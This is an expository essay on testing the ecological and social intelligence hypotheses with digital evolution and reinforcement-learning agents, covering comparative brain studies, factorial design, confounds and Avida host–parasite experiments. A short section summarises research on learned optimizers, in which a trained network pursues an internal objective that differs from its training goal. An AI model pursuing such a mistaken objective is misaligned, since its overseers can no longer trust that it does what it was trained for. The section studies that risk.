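# Testing ecological against social pressure on intelligence with experiments on artificial agents

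## The two hypotheses and why artificial agents can test them

Animals differ widely in how flexibly they behave. Some follow a few fixed routines all their lives, while others learn from a handful of trials, drop habits that no longer work, and seem to weigh the consequences of an action before taking it. Flexible behaviour needs neural tissue, which takes energy to grow and run, and biologists have two main hypotheses about what made it worth that energy. According to the ecological intelligence hypothesis, the pressure came chiefly from the non-social surroundings, such as scattered food, obstacles and changing seasons. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, it came chiefly from other animals whose behaviour affects an individual's own success.

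### The ecological hypothesis

The primatologist Katharine Milton proposed that large brains evolved because they let animals adjust their behaviour to the problems of foraging. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* gives examples of the skills involved. An ambush predator must restrain itself as it approaches its prey, and a forager must leave a patch that used to yield food but no longer does. Fruit-eating primates must also remember where food is across a large area, and they often have to work to get at it.

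*How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* (Cauchoix and Chaine, 2016) describes several versions of the ecological hypothesis: the hard part may be finding and extracting food, coping with food that varies over space and time, or holding a large territory. It treats the "cognitive buffer" hypothesis, associated with Daniel Sol, as a separate attempt to reconcile the ecological and social hypotheses. On this view, a large brain protects an animal against new conditions of any kind by producing suitable behaviour where no routine exists. In practice, tests of the cognitive buffer hypothesis lean towards the ecological side. For example, *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) used satellite data to measure how much the productivity of ecosystems varies over time, and found relatively larger brains in species that live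 with more variation.

### The social hypothesis

Chance and Mead suggested in 1953 that social life drove primate intelligence. Alison Jolly used evidence from lemurs to argue for the idea in 1966, and Nicholas Humphrey stated it in general form in 1976. Robin Dunbar later turned the idea into a claim about brain size, the "social brain hypothesis", and reported in 1992 that primate species with larger groups score higher on a measure of brain size.

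Researchers disagree about what makes social life mentally demanding. Byrne and Whiten, who proposed the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, say it is rivalry. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) restates this in terms of information: where interests conflict, an animal gains by predicting others and by making itself harder to predict, for instance through deception. Moll and Tomasello argue that competition is enough to explain the brains of other primates, but that human brains grew to handle cooperation, including joint goals, communication and teaching. They call this the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) reject this contrast because monkeys and apes already live in groups that are cooperative solutions to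 problems such as predation. They add that an explanation made for a single species should be a last resort.

Another variant concerns learning from others. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna and colleagues credit Whiten and van Schaik with the name "cultural intelligence hypothesis" for the idea that culture drove brain growth in great apes. They also note that Humphrey stressed social learning from the start, before later work shifted the emphasis to scheming and maintaining relationships.

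These variants can have opposite effects, which matters to anyone who plans to add "a social condition" to an experiment. Hahn and colleagues observe that social life can reduce cognitive demands as well as increase them. Every animal that hears an alarm call learns about the predator, whoever gave the call. Long-term partners whose reproductive success depends on each other may do best by being as predictable as possible. Australian magpies that grow up in larger groups do better on cognitive tests, and in those groups several females breed and interests conflict. Pied babblers live in groups of relatives with one dominant breeding pair, and their group size showed no relation to test performance. Hahn and colleagues think the difference in conflict probably explains these results, though a comparison of two species can hardly establish that.

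### Comparing living species

Most tests of either hypothesis compare species. Researchers regress brain size on measures of diet, habitat and social life, and account for similarities that related species share through common descent. Two recent studies of this kind got different results.

Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, analysed 1,886 species. They removed each variable from their model in turn and counted it as meaningful if the model's support fell by more than 2 units on a standard index (AIC). Support fell by 15.3 units without foraging technique, 13.0 without the strength of the bond between mates and 6.0 without territoriality. Diet and migration did not meet the threshold. Social variables therefore mattered, but in an odd pattern. Weakly bonded species had smaller brains than solitary species,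 and strongly bonded species did not have larger ones. Strongly territorial species did have larger brains, which suits the rivalry variant better than the idea that close company alone demands intelligence. None of these variables explained much more than one per cent of the variation in brain size, and in three of the 13 bird groups they examined separately, none of the variables predicted it.

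Cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) are a natural contrast, because many have large brains but live alone. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) used data on 79 species to test a prediction from a formal model of brain growth. Species that live on or near the seafloor, a habitat generally richer in food and in other species than open water, had larger brains, by an estimated 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). The estimate for gregarious species was −0.26 (−0.60 to 0.17), so the data show no clear relation between gregariousness and brain size. Despite its title, the paper makes no causal claim. It also provides only a limited test of the social hypothesis, because none of the octopuses in the sample is gregarious and the social variable records only whether a species is solitary.

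The bird study finds a role for social variables but the cephalopod study does not, and neither finds that living in closer company is associated with a larger brain. Evidence from other animals supports the social hypothesis more strongly. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion about primates in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. A meta-analysis by Speechley and colleagues, cited in *Does the Post‐Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?*, found general support for the social hypothesis across and within species. Most of the supporting studies are of mammals and birds.

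Data on more species would narrow the intervals but would not show what caused what. Basava and colleagues offer three explanations for their result: complex habitats select for large brains, large brains let animals move into complex habitats, or habitat goes with some other trait that evolves together with the brain. Sayol and colleagues face the same doubt about birds, whose large brains may have evolved before the move into seasonal regions. The problem is worse for social life, because a group's structure results from its members' decisions. As Hahn and colleagues argue, cognition shapes the social structure that is supposed to have selected for it. All such studies also infer past pressures from present conditions, but a species' diet or group size today may be a poor guide to the conditions under which its brain evolved. Cauchoix and Chaine list this and the correlational nature of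 the data as the method's two major drawbacks.

Brain size is a doubtful measure of cognition. Bees and ants are capable of complex behavior with very small brains. Food-storing songbirds differ from other songbirds in parts of the hippocampus and in some kinds of spatial memory, but their brains are no larger overall. The choice of brain measure can also affect which hypothesis the data support. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality correlates with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, whereas diet correlates with brain size relative to the body.

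Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, showed how much ordinary modelling choices can affect the conclusions. In a sample of at most 59 species of crows and their relatives, one measure of environmental variation predicted brain size and another did not. Reclassifying partly migratory species as residents moved the first measure past the threshold of significance. The estimated effects changed little, so part of the problem is small samples and the habit of treating results as simply significant or not. Hooper and colleagues also object to treating the hypotheses as rivals, because under both, animals gather information to cope with uncertainty, and because social animals solve ecological problems in groups.

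Biologists can run some experiments on the evolution of cognition. Cauchoix and Chaine describe fruit flies that researchers bred for learning ability over 15 generations, and guppies bred for larger or smaller brains, whose relative brain size differed by 9% after two generations. Because these experiments select on the trait directly, they are good evidence that learning and brain size can respond to selection, but they don't show which surroundings would have selected for those traits in nature.

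### What artificial agents add

With artificial agents, an experimenter can change the surroundings instead. She can scatter the food more widely without changing the other agents, let the other agents adapt without changing the food, or do both, using a factorial design to run every combination. She can repeat a run from the same starting point with different random numbers to learn whether its outcome was typical or a fluke, whereas the evolution of large brains in octopuses happened once and cannot be rerun. She can also save every ancestor or stage of training, return to the point where a skill appeared, and restart from there under changed conditions. She does not need to use brain size as a proxy for cognition, because she can test an agent's behaviour directly and probe its network for signs of planning, which means choosing actions by representing their consequences, evaluating them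 and revising the choice.

Artificial agents differ from animals in ways that limit what these experiments can show. An experiment can establish that a certain pressure is enough to produce planning in a certain kind of agent, or that it fails to do so in a fair trial, but it cannot establish what happened to early primates. Some important biological factors are also absent unless the experimenter adds them. For example, a brain uses calories that the animal has to obtain, while a network of fixed size uses none of its agent's energy.

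There are two main ways to produce such agents. The first is digital evolution, in which self-copying computer programs mutate, compete and evolve. In Avida, the best-known platform, each program is a short list of instructions that copies itself line by line into a limited space, and copying errors act as mutations. Programs that perform useful computations earn extra processing time, so they copy themselves faster and crowd out the rest. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started 50 populations from a program that could only copy itself, and rewarded nine logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50 populations they rewarded only the hardest operation, and it never evolved. The experiment manipulated the environment and replicated both conditions, and the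 saved ancestry let the researchers trace a successful line mutation by mutation, including some steps that were harmful when they occurred.

The second way is reinforcement learning. A single agent, usually a neural network, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose an agent on a small grid gets 1 point for reaching food and loses 0.01 for every step, with γ set to 1. At first it moves at random. A run that reaches the food in 12 steps scores 0.88, and one that lasts 60 steps without finding food scores −0.60. Over many runs, training makes the moves typical of high-scoring runs more probable and other moves less probable. Agents do not reproduce or die in this process, so "pressure"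 here means whatever the reward favours in training, whereas in digital evolution it means selection.

Experimenters can add social pressure by putting a second agent on the grid that can take the food first. In self-play, the partner or opponent is a copy of the agent, so when one improves, the other soon has to deal with that improvement. This is an easy way to produce ever harder opponents, but it makes it difficult to separate the effects of the opponent's presence, its skill and its tendency to adapt, because all three are introduced together.

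The two methods can also be combined. In some systems, an outer process, which may be evolution, tunes how an agent learns, and an inner process does the learning within each agent's lifetime. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, compare these two processes to evolution and individual development. Their paper, which contains no experiment, mainly applies hypotheses from human behavioural ecology, the study of human behaviour as adaptation to the environment, to reinforcement learning. In the discussion, they also suggest that learning agents, especially several learning together, are an underused tool for behavioural ecologists.

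Several of the hypotheses they collect are concrete enough to test. One is that constant surroundings favour innate behaviour, while surroundings that change noticeably between generations but slowly within one favour learning. In their scheme, a variable climate changes the food supply and the threat from predators, which alters how much individuals compete and cooperate, and the resulting social life then alters the environment. If this is roughly right, ecological and social pressure seldom vary independently in nature, so separating their effects requires building a world in which they do.

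### Learned optimizers

Researchers in AI safety have their own reason to want the answer. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer; "learned optimizer" is the plainer name. Their precedent is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who plan in pursuit of many other things. They worry that the network's internal objective may differ from the one used in training. If food always lay beside a lamp during training, for example, a network might learn to search for lamps. It would score perfectly while the food and the lamp stayed together, but if someone moved the lamp, it would plan just as competently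 to reach the wrong place.

Which tasks favour such a network? Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that diverse ones do, and they support this with a small model. Say that training has a fixed amount of optimization N to spend and that the agent will meet P equally likely kinds of situation. Training can tune separate responses for each kind, or it can spend an amount x on making the agent good at searching for itself, which yields a benefit f(x) in every situation. The optimization that bears on any one situation is then

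(N − x)/P + f(x).

Unlike search, tuned responses have to divide their budget among all P kinds. If search has diminishing returns, the best split lies where the slope of f equals 1/P, so with a larger P, more of the budget should go to search. A second conjecture is that training methods that favour simple networks should favour search when the required behaviour is complex, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of special rules. A third is that a network that has to predict humans, who often act as optimizers, must in some way represent optimization and could reuse that machinery to do its own optimizing.

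These arguments date from 2019, were made without experiments, and only partly match the biologists' dispute. The argument about diversity resembles the environmental-variability version of the ecological hypothesis. But P counts kinds of situation whatever their source, so a hundred different opponents would raise it, just as a hundred different mazes would. Only the third conjecture gives social pressure an effect of its own, and only if what holds for predicting humans also holds for predicting other artificial agents.

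## Laying out an experiment that separates the two pressures

An experimenter who wants to separate the two pressures must first turn each hypothesis into factors, meaning features of the world that she can set one at a time. In nature they tend to change together. Larger primate groups, for example, face more direct competition for food patches and range further each day, as Shultz and Dunbar note, so a bigger group means harder foraging as well as more relationships to manage. In an artificial world, these are the main factors to choose from:

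| Pressure | Factor | One setting | A contrasting setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Presence | The agent is alone | Others share its map |
| Social | Number | One other agent | Many |
| Social | Adaptation | Others never change | Others learn or evolve along with the agent |
| Social | Interests | Another's gain is the agent's gain | Another's gain is the agent's loss |
| Ecological | Number of levels | One map | Thousands of maps |
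| Ecological | Spatial structure | Open ground, food everywhere | Walls, food in patches |
| Ecological | Change over time | Food stays where it is | Patches move or run out |
| Ecological | Predictability | Changes follow a fixed cycle | Changes come at random |
| Ecological | Hidden information | The agent sees the whole map | It sees only nearby cells |

Some of these conditions only require turning one process off. In digital evolution, according to *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* (2021), experimenters can turn off mutation while organisms go on interacting, or turn off interaction while they go on evolving. A solitary condition is harder to arrange, because programs in Avida compete for space even if they do nothing else to each other. If the experimenter also limits a resource, every organism that uses it makes it less valuable to the rest. "Alone" in such a system can only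 mean that organisms cannot sense or act on each other, while in reinforcement learning it can mean that there is only one agent on the map.

### Whether a predator counts as social

Biologists usually treat predators as part of the ecology. Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, groups predators and parasites with climate and diet as ecological explanations, and limits social explanations to interactions within a species. But *Increased juvenile predation is not associated with evolved differences in adult brain*, a study of killifish, counts the social environment among the "ecological variables".

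The label also doesn't settle which hypothesis evidence about predators supports. If primates live in groups partly to manage outside threats, as *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* argues, predation may favour large groups, which may in turn favour large brains. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* found that relative brain size differed between paired primate species when one of them lived more on the ground, which the paper uses as an index of predation risk. That result fits either hypothesis. Hunting is also hard to classify. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* proposes that deceiving prey links the social and foraging explanations, since the hunter has to anticipate another mind to eat.

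In AI training, a predator that learns is much like any other opponent that learns, so a distinction from Gavrilets's models is more useful here than the species boundary. In his "us versus nature" games, a group succeeds if its effort is high enough, whatever neighbouring groups do. In his "us versus them" games, only effort relative to other groups counts, which favours an arms race. Gavrilets puts defence against predators in the "nature" class, which is reasonable for a predator of fixed skill. But when a predator improves along with its prey, effort that used to be enough no longer is, and the prey is in a relative contest.

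The experimenter therefore has to state whether she is testing sociality or co-adaptation. To test sociality, she compares agents that live among their own kind, share the same needs and meet repeatedly to agents that don't. To test co-adaptation, she puts other agents in both conditions but lets them adapt in only one. These other agents can be rivals or predators.

In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) came close to crossing the two pressures. They evolved prey in Avida for two million time steps, about 19,500 prey generations, with and without predators that evolved alongside them, in 30 runs per treatment. They measured behavioural intelligence as the share of a prey's instructions that used information from its sensors. It reached 0.094 with predators (95% interval 0.070 to 0.120) and 0.050 without (0.038 to 0.061).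 They also added 25 pairs of barriers to the world, 5 to 20 cells long, and detected no effect. They reported no estimate of an interaction.

This result doesn't establish that social pressure matters more than ecological pressure. Prey without predators still lived among some 700 other prey, so the experiment did not vary sociality as biologists use the term. The predators were both present and evolving, so the results also don't show whether their evolution mattered or only their presence. And the barriers probably put only mild ecological pressure on the prey. There were about 90 cells for each prey, food grew back in every cell within 100 time steps, and a prey needed ten units to reproduce. The null result for barriers is therefore weak evidence about the effect of scattered or shifting food.

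### The four cells and their formulas

Suppose an experimenter picks one social factor and one ecological factor, gives each two settings, 0 and 1, and runs all four combinations, or cells. Y is the average outcome in a cell, such as the percentage of held-out levels (levels kept out of training) that the agents solve. Its subscript gives the social setting first and the ecological setting second, so Y₁₀ is the average outcome with the social factor at 1 and the ecological factor at 0.

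| | Agent alone | Others present |
|---|---|---|
| One level | Y00 | Y10 |
| Many levels | Y01 | Y11 |

The main effect of each factor is its average effect over the two settings of the other:

Social = ½[(Y10 − Y00) + (Y11 − Y01)]

Ecological = ½[(Y01 − Y00) + (Y11 − Y10)]

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of company changes when the environment becomes varied:

Interaction = (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00) = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

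Suppose agents trained on one level solve 20% of the test levels, whether they train alone or with other agents. Agents trained on many levels solve 30% if they train alone and 60% if they train with others. A laboratory that studies only social pressure, and always trains on many levels, would compare 60% with 30% and report that other agents add 30 points. The measurement would be correct, but the general claim would be wrong, because other agents add nothing on a single level. A second laboratory that always trains agents together would compare 60% with 20% and attribute 40 points to varied levels. The two reported effects add up to 70 points, although the total rise from 20% to 60% is only 40 points.

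The full design gives a social effect of 15, an ecological effect of 25 and an interaction of 30. The main effects are misleading on their own. The social effect of 15, for example, is an average, because the company of other agents adds 0 points in one environment and 30 in the other. A paper should report the four cell means first.

Whether two factors interact, and how strongly, can depend on the scale used. Suppose the mean score is 10 with neither factor, 20 with either one alone and 40 with both. The interaction is 10 points, but each factor doubles the score whether or not the other is present, so on a logarithmic scale the interaction is zero. A ceiling can also create a spurious negative interaction: if either factor alone brings agents close to 100%, adding the other can barely raise the score. The experimenter should fix the scale in advance and make the test hard enough that the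 best cell stays well below the maximum. With equally many, equally noisy runs in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so a study with just enough runs to detect a main effect will often miss an interaction of the same size.

All four groups need the same test. Wagner and colleagues moved their evolved prey into new worlds without predators and let each population compete against all 30 from the other treatment. Populations that had evolved with predators won a median of 23.5 contests, compared with 7 for the others. Because no predators were present, the result reflects evolved differences between the prey rather than immediate reactions to predators. In a solitary test, agents trained in company may do badly just because an empty map is unfamiliar. A second test, with unfamiliar agents on unfamiliar levels, helps to detect this.

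### What each hypothesis predicts

In their pure forms, the hypotheses predict different patterns. In the table, a plus sign means a positive effect and a minus sign means a negative one.

| Hypothesis | Pattern of cell means | Social | Ecological | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only social pressure matters | Y10 ≈ Y11, both above Y00 ≈ Y01 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Only ecological pressure matters | Y01 ≈ Y11, both above Y00 ≈ Y10 | 0 | + | 0 |
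| Both matter, independently | Y11 exceeds Y00 by the sum of the separate gains | + | + | 0 |
| Combined: each needs the other | Y11 above the other three, which are equal | + | + | + |
| Either one is enough | Y00 below the other three, which are equal | + | + | − |

The combined hypothesis has some support in biology. Gavrilets describes a scenario in which an increasingly unstable climate made learning from others more advantageous than learning alone. Company would then matter most where the surroundings change. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found evidence in primates for both ecological factors, particularly diet, and sociality. Their result fits any of the last three rows, because an association with each factor separately doesn't show how the two combine. The last row would follow from Hubinger and colleagues' conjecture that a larger number of distinct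 situations favours search, if agents that have already learned to search gain little from more variety.

Most biologists claim only that one pressure mattered more than the other. A natural way to test this is to compare the sizes of the two main effects, but those sizes depend on the settings chosen for each factor. Increasing the number of levels from one to ten is a smaller change than increasing it from one to ten thousand, and there is no common unit for comparing either change with the addition of one rival. If the social effect is larger than the ecological one, that may be only because the experimenter made a bigger social change. Running three or four settings of each factor shows whether its effect is still growing at the highest setting. Any claim about which pressure matters more should state the range of settings over which it holds.

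### Keeping the conditions equal

The formulas isolate the two factors only if nothing else differs between the cells, and adding other agents nearly always changes something else.

When other agents are added, the first thing to change is usually the difficulty of the task. In the competitive worlds of *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2018), agents that land on the same cell split the reward there, so an agent that behaves exactly as before can earn less once it has company. Wagner and colleagues introduced a similar side effect. Their prey lost 10% of its stored food in each failed attack, so predators also made foraging more demanding. To detect the problem, the experimenter can run a simple reference agent, such as one that moves at random, in all four conditions before any training. If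 its success rates differ, she can adjust the food supply until they match. Equalizing the success rates of the trained agents would be a mistake, because better planning is one of the things that raises success. The guppy experiment in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* dealt with the foraging problem by giving the fish unlimited food.

Other agents also block paths and fill the field of view. A solitary condition can match this with obstacles that move like agents and eat at the same rate but respond to nothing. An earlier version of the world used by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had two similar objects, called Good and Evil, which repeated a fixed sequence of moves and left positive and negative rewards behind them. If agents trained among such obstacles do as well as agents trained among real companions, the benefit came from the motion and competition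 for food, and the companions' responses added nothing.

Conditions that give each agent the same number of training steps can still differ in total steps across agents or in steps per level. *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compared self-play with training in populations of three and five. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, so the totals were 10, 30 and 50 million. This fairly compares how different partners affect one learner, but not what each setup achieves with the same amount of computing. Varying the levels raises a similar problem. Ten million steps spread over 1,000 levels leave 10,000 per level, so conditions with different numbers of levels cannot match in both total steps and steps per level. The usual choice is to equalise the focal agent's total steps.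 If its score is still rising in any of the four cells when training stops, all four should continue until their scores level off. Where a rival can end an episode early, the report should also give the number of episodes.

An agent that has to notice others needs inputs for them, and the extra inputs enlarge its network. Every cell should therefore use the same network, with unused inputs set to zero. Even then, the network may be too small for the cell that combines varied levels with other agents, which would lower Y11 and make the interaction look negative. Repeating the experiment with a network twice the size would help check for this. If Y11 rises much more than the other means, capacity was probably the limit. In digital evolution, capacity may itself evolve. Wagner and colleagues set no limit on program length, and experiments that do the same can measure length as an outcome.

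When partners adapt, a move that works early in training may fail later against the same partner. Agents may then score badly because training never settled, even if the presence of other agents does favour planning. Typical signs are scores that swing and new versions that lose to old ones. Experimenters can detect this by testing agents against a fixed panel of opponents. Chen and colleagues tested every agent against four saved stages of a separately trained one. Wagner and colleagues took predators from the middle of each run and set them on prey from every stage. The predators' attacks succeeded about a third less often against the latest prey than against the earliest, so the prey had improved. To match the conditions, the experimenter can change the solitary agents' levels during training at a similar pace, or replay opponents recorded in an earlier run.

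Population size matters mostly in digital evolution, where a larger population tries out more mutations and loses fewer good ones by chance. Predators shrink the prey population, so a difference between treatments could come from population size alone. Wagner and colleagues capped populations without predators at 700 and, in the treatment with predators, made attacks fail whenever there were fewer than 700 prey. The equivalent mistake in reinforcement learning is to compare the best of five agents from one condition with the only agent from another. Chen and colleagues avoided this by averaging over every trained agent.

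### Checking that the factors were active

An experiment with well-matched conditions still can't test social pressure if the other agents make no difference. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives an example in which two agents solve two separate, identical mazes that the designer calls one environment. Even if the designer averages their rewards, so that each agent's score depends on the other's, there is no social interaction because neither agent can perceive or affect what the other does.

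Chen and colleagues offer a numerical check called Level of Influence. It measures how much an agent's reward depends on which partner it meets, with its own behaviour held fixed. Let φ be the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), θ the partner's policy and R the agent's total reward in a game. Then

Level of Influence = Σ_φ P(φ) Σ_θ P(θ) · D[ P(R | θ, φ) ‖ P(R | φ) ]

where P(R | θ, φ) is the distribution of rewards with one particular partner, P(R | φ) is the distribution over all partners pooled, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose there are two equally likely partners. If the agent always scores 1 with one and 0 with the other, Level of Influence is 1 bit, because knowing the partner settles the reward completely. If it scores 1 half the time with either, the value is 0.

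To estimate it, they trained agents in self-play and saved them at several stages. They then paired four late versions of one agent with nine versions of each of five others, from near-beginners to fully trained, and compared the rewards. They repeated this on four maps in each of four games, where two agents collect resources and then meet for an exchange such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The estimates ranged from 0.98 to 1.44. Within each game, the higher a map's estimate, the more agents tended to gain from training with varied partners, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because each correlation rests on four maps and one of 0.87 would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

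For a factorial experiment, the differences between maps are the most useful of these results. Two maps were the same size, but one had obstacles. In the game Stag Hunt, Level of Influence was 1.42 on the open map and 1.06 on the one with obstacles, and it was also lower with obstacles in two of the other three games. Changing the environment can thus weaken or strengthen the social factor, and an interaction might appear only because agents met more often in one environment than in the other. The experimenter should measure Level of Influence in both cells that contain other agents.

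Level of Influence has limits as a measure. Chen and colleagues report that estimates vary a lot and that values from games with different rewards aren't comparable, so it can't be used to rank a cooperative condition against a competitive one. Estimates of this type also tend to be above zero when each pair plays only a few games, even if partners don't affect the agent's score. Shuffling the partners' labels and recomputing the estimate gives a baseline. In the two mazes with averaged rewards, Level of Influence would be high because a better partner raises the agent's score.

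Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore measure reward dependency and action dependency separately. Reward dependency is the average difference in an agent's expected reward when the other participants change, and action dependency is the average difference in its actions. Either can occur without the other, and the two-maze example has only reward dependency. If neither rises above its baseline, the treatment has failed, so a social effect near zero is not evidence against the social hypothesis.

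The ecological factor needs a check too. Wagner and colleagues altered the sensors of evolved prey so that they always reported no food. Prey that had evolved with predators lost 9.8% of their fitness (95% interval 4.1 to 15.9), so they had been using sight to forage. Prey that had evolved without predators showed no detectable loss. The same method works for varied levels. If the trained agent's score doesn't fall when whatever differs between the levels is hidden from it, the agent was following a fixed routine and didn't have to deal with the variety.

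## Switching the adaptation of other agents on and off

The experiment by Wagner and colleagues did not show whether the predators' evolution mattered or only their presence. To find out, an experimenter has to add conditions in which other agents are present but don't respond to the focal agent. That gives four conditions, each adding one feature to the one above it.

| Condition | What the other agents do | What this adds | What a higher score than in the row above rules out |
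|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, because there are none | | |
| Frozen | Act, but never learn or evolve | Company | That company makes no difference |
| Replayed | Change on a schedule recorded in an earlier run | Change over time | That unchanging company does just as well |
| Co-adapting | Change in response to the focal agent | Response | That changing company does just as well, even if it responds to nothing |

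The difference between the last condition and the first is the sum of three steps:

Co-adapting − None = (Frozen − None) + (Replayed − Frozen) + (Co-adapting − Replayed)

Suppose agents from the four conditions solve 30%, 38%, 41% and 55% of the held-out levels. The presence of other agents then adds 8 percentage points, their change over time adds 3, and the other agents' response adds the remaining 14. An experimenter who ran only the first and last conditions would wrongly attribute all 25 points to co-adaptation.

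The size of each step depends on which opponents the experimenter freezes. A frozen beginner adds little to an empty map, and a frozen expert may beat a new agent so thoroughly that the agent learns nothing. A recorded sequence runs from weak opponents to strong ones, so the step from frozen to replayed opponents combines the effect of change over time with the effect of an order of difficulty that is helpful to a learner.

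### Hosts and parasites in Avida

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) ran all four conditions, with parasites as the other agents. A host had to perform at least one of nine logic functions to take up the resource it needed to reproduce. A parasite could infect any host with which it shared a function, and then took 80% of the host's processing time. A host therefore benefited from performing a function that few of the parasites around it could perform. Hosts got no extra reward for harder functions, unlike in the experiment by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues.

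The programs had only one built-in logic operation, NAND, and had to assemble every other logic function from it. The smallest number of NAND operations that a function requires is therefore an objective measure of its complexity. This number is 1 for the simplest functions, such as NOT, and 5 for the most complex, EQU, which checks whether two inputs are equal. Zaman and colleagues scored each host by its most complex function and averaged the scores over the population.

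Every run began with a single host that could perform only NOT, and lasted 500,000 updates (Avida's unit of time), or nearly 8,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. Fifty populations evolved without parasites. In another fifty, the experimenters added 400 parasites early on and let both hosts and parasites evolve. EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of those without. The true rate without parasites could still be as high as about 7%, so EQU may be possible without them, but the difference between the two groups is far too large to be chance.

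Complexity rose a little even without parasites. Programs simpler than the ancestor could not reproduce, so random change could only raise complexity from its starting point. In another treatment, the experimenters removed all parasites halfway through. These "cured" hosts ended up simpler than hosts that kept their parasites, but more complex than hosts that never had any. Much of the complexity therefore lasted only while parasites were present. Other runs started with hosts and parasites that could perform only EQU. Complexity then fell as hosts escaped parasites by switching to easier functions, but it levelled off well above that of hosts without parasites. Populations with parasites seem to have settled at about the same complexity whether they started low or high.

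#### Why parasites favoured complexity

An arms race doesn't fully explain this result, because harder functions gave hosts no special protection. A host was safe from a parasite if the two shared no function, however simple the host's function was. Hosts and parasites could have switched between two easy functions forever. The first new function to evolve was usually NAND, which is as simple as NOT.

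Zaman and colleagues argue that parasite populations retain a memory of past hosts. Most hosts performed only one function, but parasites often performed four or five, including some that hosts had since dropped. Parasites could therefore still infect a host line that returned to an old function. Hosts could escape only by switching to functions that hosts had not yet used, and most of those were harder. To support this, they calculated, for each function, the share of parasites that could not infect a host with that function. As the runs went on, the safest functions shifted from the easy ones to the hard ones.

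They tested this explanation with a "challenge" treatment that had no populations. They picked one mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then one mutant parasite that could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds, so a host had to resist only the latest parasite. As the explanation predicts, hosts ended up no more complex than those that evolved without parasites (p = 0.43). But each host line went through only 50 selected mutants, compared with thousands of generations in the other treatments, and the shortest program for EQU needs nearly 20 instructions that work together. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from having too few steps to evolve anything complicated.

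#### Frozen and replayed parasites

To freeze or replay parasites, Zaman and colleagues used lists of parasite genotypes saved every 1,000 updates during the original runs. Whenever a parasite reproduced, its offspring received a genotype drawn at random from a saved list instead of its parent's genotype. In the frozen treatment, the list came from the midpoint of an original run and never changed. In the replayed treatment, the program moved on to the next saved list every 1,000 updates.

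The paper's Mann–Whitney U statistics can be converted into the probability that a randomly chosen run from one treatment has more complex hosts than a randomly chosen run from another, counting ties as half. A value of 50% means no difference.

| First treatment | Second treatment | Chance that the first has more complex hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Co-adapting parasites | No parasites | 92% |
| Frozen parasites | No parasites | About 68% |
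| Replayed parasites | No parasites | About 62% |
| Co-adapting parasites | Frozen parasites | About 79% |
| Co-adapting parasites | Replayed parasites | About 77% |

All five differences are statistically significant. The presence of parasites alone made hosts more complex, and parasites that responded to the hosts made them more complex still. There is no sign that change in the parasites over time increased host complexity by itself, because hosts with replayed parasites gained no more complexity over the parasite-free group than hosts with frozen parasites did.

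Parasite extinctions make the replayed result harder to interpret. Hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of the replayed runs, compared with 12 of the 50 co-adapting runs and 3 of the 49 frozen ones, so most hosts in the replayed treatment spent part of the experiment without parasites. Many of these extinctions probably happened because recorded parasites can't adapt to hosts that evolve in a different direction. But the comparison doesn't show whether replayed parasites exert less pressure while they are alive or just die out sooner. An experimenter could test this by adding new parasites from the current list to any population that loses its own.

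Assigning parasite genotypes at random prevented new mutations, as intended, but it also stopped successful parasites from becoming more common. The advantage of co-adapting parasites could therefore come from new mutations or from the spread of successful existing types. A further condition, in which parasites inherit their parents' genotype but never mutate, would test whether changes in how common the existing types are can produce the advantage without new mutations.

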